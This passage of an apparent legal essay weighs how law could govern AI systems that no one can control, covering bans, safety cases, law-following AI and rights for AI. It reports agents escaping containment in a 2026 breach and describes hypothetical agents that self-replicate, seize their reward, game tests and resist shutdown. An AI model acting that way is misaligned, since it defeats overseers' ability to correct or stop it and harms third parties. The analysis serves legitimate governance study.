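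Precaution can also cause deaths. The law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option, because restrictions create risks of their own. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident raised electricity prices enough to cause at least 1,280 deaths, because people heated their homes less. They concluded that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident itself.

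Suppose a one-year delay would prevent an AI disaster that would kill a million people, but would also hold back a medical system that would save 2,000 lives that year. The delay saves lives on average if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%:

2,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.2%

If the chance of disaster is 1%, the delay prevents 10,000 expected deaths, and if it is 0.01%, only 100. Both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about the delay. Irreversibility doesn't settle the disagreement either, because ending the delay can't bring back patients who died waiting. Irreversibility is a stronger reason to delay if the disaster could destroy society's ability to recover.

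In law, the precautionary principle is milder than the slogans for and against it. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate danger to people. The court said that the EU needn't wait for proof that the drug was making human infections harder to treat, but couldn't act on a "purely hypothetical" risk and had to assess the science as thoroughly as it could. Under the European Commission's 2000 guidance, precautionary measures must be proportionate, and officials must review them as new evidence arrives. Officials may also require the producer to supply that evidence.

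The leading opinion in *Benzene* let the agency make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, so the judges were less demanding than the result suggests. Sceptics who follow it should therefore be willing to act on repeated incidents, independent experiments and a well-supported account of how harm could happen, even without a precise probability. Supporters of precaution would act on less, perhaps a plausible route to catastrophe and a failed attempt at containment. To lift a restriction, they would want outside experts to show that the containment holds and the off switch works. No developer could satisfy them if they insisted on proof that a model could never do harm.

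Both sides can cite the Hugging Face breach. It shows that agents can defeat their containment, but they did limited damage, and OpenAI says its monitors would have caught them in time. The breach would give the EU a good case that the risk from hacking tests is no longer hypothetical, so the rule about disconnected computers would probably survive a challenge. A ban on training more capable models to prevent a possible future catastrophe would be much harder to defend, because the evidence for that risk is mainly arguments and laboratory experiments.

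## Systems that no person or company can control

Supporters of such a ban most fear a catastrophe in which people permanently lose control of an AI system more capable than they are. The system would act against their wishes, and they would be unable to correct it or switch it off. Nobody has shown that such a system exists. This possibility matters to lawyers because liability and regulation put pressure on a person or company, which achieves little if that person or company can no longer change what the system does.

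### Court orders and recalls

Suppose a shipping company's AI agent copies itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries, pays the rent by trading cryptocurrency, and keeps breaking into ports' booking systems to move the company's cargo up the queue. A port that loses business can sue the company and may well win damages, but the break-ins would continue because the company cannot control the agent.

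The port would rather have an injunction, a court order to stop. Judges usually enforce injunctions through civil contempt, which means fining or jailing people until they comply. But the US Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Rylander* (1983) that being currently unable to comply is a defence. A judge might still find a way to punish the company for letting the agent escape. That could make other companies more careful, but it wouldn't stop the agent.

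Recalls have the same weakness. A carmaker can recall a faulty car because it knows who bought the car and a mechanic can replace the part. A developer that has published a model's weights can't get the copies back from strangers' computers. If an agent copied itself onto other computers, its developer would have the same problem without having chosen to release the weights.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, writes that licensing, liability and sanctions all "presume enforceability". He suggests that a superintelligence (a system that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task) might predict and defeat any attempt to restrain it, or manipulate people into helping it. He gives no evidence that this will happen, but a much simpler program has already escaped its author's control. When Robert Morris saw how fast his worm was spreading in 1988, he and a friend sent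 an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late. A court could convict Morris, but it could not have stopped the worm by ordering him to do so. Programmers at several universities stopped it within days, partly because it couldn't adapt to what they did.

In the 2026 incidents, by contrast, OpenAI's agents ran on the company's own computers, which its staff could switch off. OpenAI could therefore have obeyed a court order on 12 July to shut the agents down, but for several days nobody there knew that there was an attack to stop. Hugging Face locked the agents out once it noticed them.

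### Whether government needs comparable minds

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the difficulty is more fundamental than enforcement. He writes that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of the people who govern and the people they govern. For example, legislators can question a central banker because they can follow the answers, at least with help from their own economists.

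He draws six conditions from political theory and AI safety research and applies them to an imagined superintelligent system with a limited job in government, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. He assumes the system at least tries to do its job.

| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for decisions that bind them | Fails, and needs new political theory |
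| Accountability | Overseers can see what the institution does, demand reasons and impose penalties | Weak, but technical progress might repair it |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the institution or shut it down | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | The institution has no unchecked power to interfere in people's lives, even if it never uses that power | Fails, and needs new political theory |
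| Subsidiarity | A higher authority does only what lower ones can't | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Government keeps working if the institution breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Legitimacy fails, in his view, only if people couldn't follow the system's reasoning even with full access to it. If they only lack the tools to read it, engineers may solve the problem. Subsidiarity fails because each parliament has a good reason to hand one more job to a system that does everything better. Resilience fails because a single system is a single point of failure. Several systems that check one another might avoid this.

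Rost observes that separate checks can fail together. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can still see whether it hit its inflation target, and they can influence who runs it. If overseers can't judge an institution's performance at all, they can't evaluate its explanations or know when to penalise it.

The four failures support pessimism about law less than their number suggests, because Rost's test case is an AI system that governs people, while courts and regulators are trying to govern AI systems. The runaway shipping agent has no public authority, so there is no question of whether that authority is legitimate or should be exercised at a lower level. The conditions that matter most for regulating it are accountability and corrigibility, the two that Rost thinks AI systems might meet with technical progress.

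His argument is also partly circular. One objection to it is that democratic theory was bound to reject a ruler whom nobody can understand. He replies that the same conditions give mixed results for central banks, emergency powers and other existing institutions. But he defines a "radical" gap in ability as one large enough to break the checks that work on those institutions, so the checks fail by definition. The definition doesn't show that any real system will open up so large a gap, and he gives no way to measure the gap.

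People can sometimes judge a system without understanding it. A beginner can see that a chess program wins, and staff at a port can see that somebody has broken into their booking system. Rost accepts that a good track record might justify some trust, but warns that a far more capable system could shape the measures people use to judge it. That worry is serious when people have to assess something as difficult as compliance with a treaty, and less serious when they only have to check whether a database still exists.

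### AI systems as subjects, users and makers of law

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI systems to play three roles in law, including those of subject and user. He describes a start-up whose founder leaves market research, product design and the investor pitch to unsupervised agents. The agents owe no legal duties, but they are subjects of law in practice because what they do either complies with the law or breaks it. One may scrape a website in breach of its terms, and another may write a fraudulent forecast. They become users of law when they license a patent or want to sue a supplier. They can't sue in their own names, but websites already exist where they can hire people to act for them.

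AI is also starting to help draft law. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed a water meter ordinance that ChatGPT had written. Kolt adds that the United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to draft national legislation, and that some American judges have used it to research and draft opinions. In all these cases, people still vote on the law or sign the judgment.

Kolt doubts that the threat of punishment would control a superintelligent agent. A court might order people to disable the agent, alter it or confiscate its assets. But developers may not want to build in penalties that lose them business, people may be unable to carry out the order, and the agent may not respond to threats as a person or company would. An agent that accepted the law as a standard for its own conduct wouldn't need to be threatened, but nobody knows how to train such an agent reliably, or how to distinguish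 it from one that behaves well only when it detects a test.

Even an agent that obeyed every law might do a lot of damage, because legislators wrote those laws for people, who act fairly slowly and in limited numbers. Competition law, for instance, mainly forbids rivals to agree on prices. In simulations that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. If the agents of two petrol stations did the same, drivers would pay more and perhaps nobody would have broken the law. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who expects that an AI system told to maximize profit legally would find loopholes that people never notice.

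Legislators can close a loophole once they see it, but that becomes harder if AI agents draft the legislation. Kolt gives the example of an agent that writes lenient cryptocurrency rules because they would make its own transactions easier. Agents could also distort the law unintentionally. If the drafting agent and the judge's AI assistant run on the same model, they may share the same blind spots.

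Kolt acknowledges that the law has long had to deal with companies and governments, which are also more powerful than any individual and influence the rules that bind them. He calls the law's record "mixed". The comparison may be too reassuring, because companies have so far needed human employees, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or testify in court. A company staffed by AI agents would lack that check.

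### Whether such systems are remote or avoidable

Many researchers think AI systems that no person or company can control are far off or will never exist. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give one of the best-known versions of this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. According to the summary in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive gradually because bottlenecks will slow its adoption, as they have with other technologies. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

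Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power it has. An agent can run a port only if somebody connects it to the cranes, and a sensible operator would wait until the agent had proved reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on familiar safeguards such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. On this view, even a very capable system stays under control unless people carelessly give it power.

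Forecasts don't settle whether people will be able to control future AI systems. Rost cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. When they were asked instead about automating every occupation, the median date for an even chance was 2116. Neither question addressed human control.

The Hugging Face breach counts against part of the sceptics' case, because nobody had given OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face, and OpenAI hadn't waited for proof that they were reliable before testing them on a network with a route to the internet. But the agents depended on a company that could turn them off, which fits the view that capability alone doesn't bring lasting power. Whether people will avoid building something worse depends on the choices developers make while competing with one another, and the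 law can influence those choices.

Legal writers have proposed four main responses:

| Response | What the law would require or allow | Does it still assume human control? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Nobody may build capable systems that people can't safely test | Yes, as a condition of building them |
| Permission | A developer must convince a regulator that a system is safe before training or releasing it | Yes, as a condition of going ahead |
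| Law-following AI | Developers must build systems that refuse to break the law | Partly, since people write the law but the system applies it to itself |
| Duties and rights for AI | Courts could hold AI systems to duties, or enforce their contracts and protect their property | Duties do if courts must enforce them, but rights largely give it up |

### Forbidding systems that nobody can safely test

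*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science*, argues for prohibition. It focuses on agents that plan over long periods better than people do, particularly those trained by reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a system for good results. Because the developer can also withhold the reward, an agent that plans far enough ahead may do better by seizing control of the reward than by earning it, and anyone who might intervene is an obstacle. *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), a press release about the article, says this "strongly incentivizes the AI system to take humans out of the loop".

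Testing wouldn't solve the problem. A capable agent might behave well because it recognised that the test gave it no real chance to escape, and a test that did give it a real chance would be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build "sufficiently capable" agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

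A ban avoids the failure of court orders because it applies before such a system is built. Inspectors would have to find data centres and the companies that own them, which is well within a government's power. The argument for the ban is mostly theoretical, though the Hugging Face breach gives it some support. According to METR, the agents attacked another company mainly to learn how a program would score them, which is very different from trying to remove human control.

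The main objection to a ban is that nobody can say where it should start. If tests can't reveal which agents are dangerous, legislators need a substitute measure, such as training compute. Osogami (2025) objects in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that an agent's abilities may come mainly from the computation it does while running, which a limit on training would miss. Chesterman adds that prohibition may drive development underground or abroad. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restricting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, since everybody would depend on the same systems.

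### Permission based on a safety case

A permission scheme would let a developer go ahead if it could convince a regulator that its system was safe. The developer would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI companies could use safety cases to show that their systems comply with the law.

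In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments a developer could make:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- It might be able to, but outside controls would stop it.
- It could get past the controls, but it is trustworthy enough not to.
- Other AI systems that deserve trust have judged it safe.

A developer whose chatbot can't write working malware could rely on the first argument, and one that runs a loan agent with fixed spending caps could rely on the second. Neither argument would work for a system that is both dangerous and able to defeat its controls. Its developer would have to show that the system, or another AI system vouching for it, is trustworthy, which is hard when a model may recognise when it is being tested. A strict regulator would refuse permission, so the scheme would amount to a ban on the most dangerous systems until the evidence improved.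 The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had more than 133,000 signatures when Rost wrote, similarly calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it.

If a regulator decides only before release, its decision will come too late for a system that escapes during testing, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. Before training, however, nobody knows what the model will be able to do. A regulator could therefore give permission in stages, requiring a new safety case when a model's abilities pass an agreed level during training.

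A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that its long service record meant it was safe. An AI developer writing a safety case for its own model would have much more money at stake, and the regulator might understand the model less well than an engineer understands an aircraft.

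### Building systems that obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would benefit the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces this idea to agency law, which assumes that human agents have their own duty to obey the law. An accountant who falsifies the books on her employer's orders can go to prison, which gives her a good reason to refuse. An AI agent doesn't face that punishment, so its developer has to build in the refusal.

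Kolt and colleagues call the wider research field "legal alignment". They also propose that AI systems interpret unclear instructions with the methods judges use for statutes, and follow duties modelled on those of people such as trustees. They argue that laws made by elected legislatures are a more legitimate guide for these systems than rules a company writes for itself. Developers could add legal material to a model's training data, put legal duties in its standing instructions, or block actions that appear illegal. Kolt reports that simply telling an agent to follow the relevant law sometimes improves its behaviour.

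Using the law to guide AI systems is difficult, though. An agent that books a delivery from Lyon to Texas has to work out whose rules apply. A developer may train a model to pass legal compliance tests while it breaks the law in ways the tests don't detect. Kolt and colleagues also say that a well-designed system wouldn't obey laws that support genocide or slavery, but a system that chooses which laws to follow creates its own risk. They present obedience to law as a minimum, to which developers should add other safeguards.

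The bigger difficulty is reliability. An agent that obeys the law in 99.99% of its tasks would still break it 100 times in a million tasks:

0.01% × 1,000,000 = 100

That may be tolerable for parking offences but not for attacks on hospitals. Agents can also recognise a limit and ignore it, as many did in the Hugging Face attack. A developer that could make a superintelligent system reliably obey the law could probably also make it obey an instruction to stop, and would already have solved most of the control problem. Kolt and colleagues offer what they call "hopeful predictions" that legal methods will improve along with AI and that advanced systems will help keep others within the law.

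People may also be unable to stop a system that obeys the law. An AI agent could comply with every statute and still resist being switched off if no statute forbade resistance. Legislators who want to keep control would have to require AI systems to obey lawful orders to shut down.

### Duties and rights for AI systems

O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on AI agents, but those duties wouldn't stop an agent that ignored a court's judgment. Compliance would depend on the agent's design or on somebody's ability to enforce the judgment. Chesterman opposes making AI systems legal persons for now, partly because he shares Gervais and Nay's worry about shifting blame.

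Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems rights, for the sake of human safety. They would let these systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Their argument uses game theory. Suppose people and a powerful AI system can each cooperate or attack, where an attack by people means switching the system off or retraining it. In this table, with invented numbers, the first figure in each pair is the benefit to people and the second is the benefit to the AI system:

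| | AI system cooperates | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the AI system cooperates, people get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by cooperating. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by cooperating. The AI system faces the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

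Salib and Goldstein think trade could change this. If enforceable contracts let each side profit from the other's work, peace might be worth 6 to each side, while attacking a cooperative partner would yield only 4. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so contract rights would make peace possible but not guarantee it.

This approach largely replaces the assumption of human control with a bargain, which would be fragile with a system that nobody can control. If the system were strong enough to win outright, attacking might be worth 10 to it, and a peace worth 6 would no longer be enough to prevent an attack. Contracts also need a court that can enforce them against both sides, and no court could compel such a system. The proposal seems better suited to powerful AI systems that still need something from people.

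Kolt objects that the rights could make people weaker. Companies have used their legal status to influence the law in their favour, and AI systems with property of their own could do the same. A right not to be switched off would also conflict directly with proposals that make an off switch a condition of building a system. Legislators would have to offer the bargain while people could still refuse it, before knowing whether it was needed.
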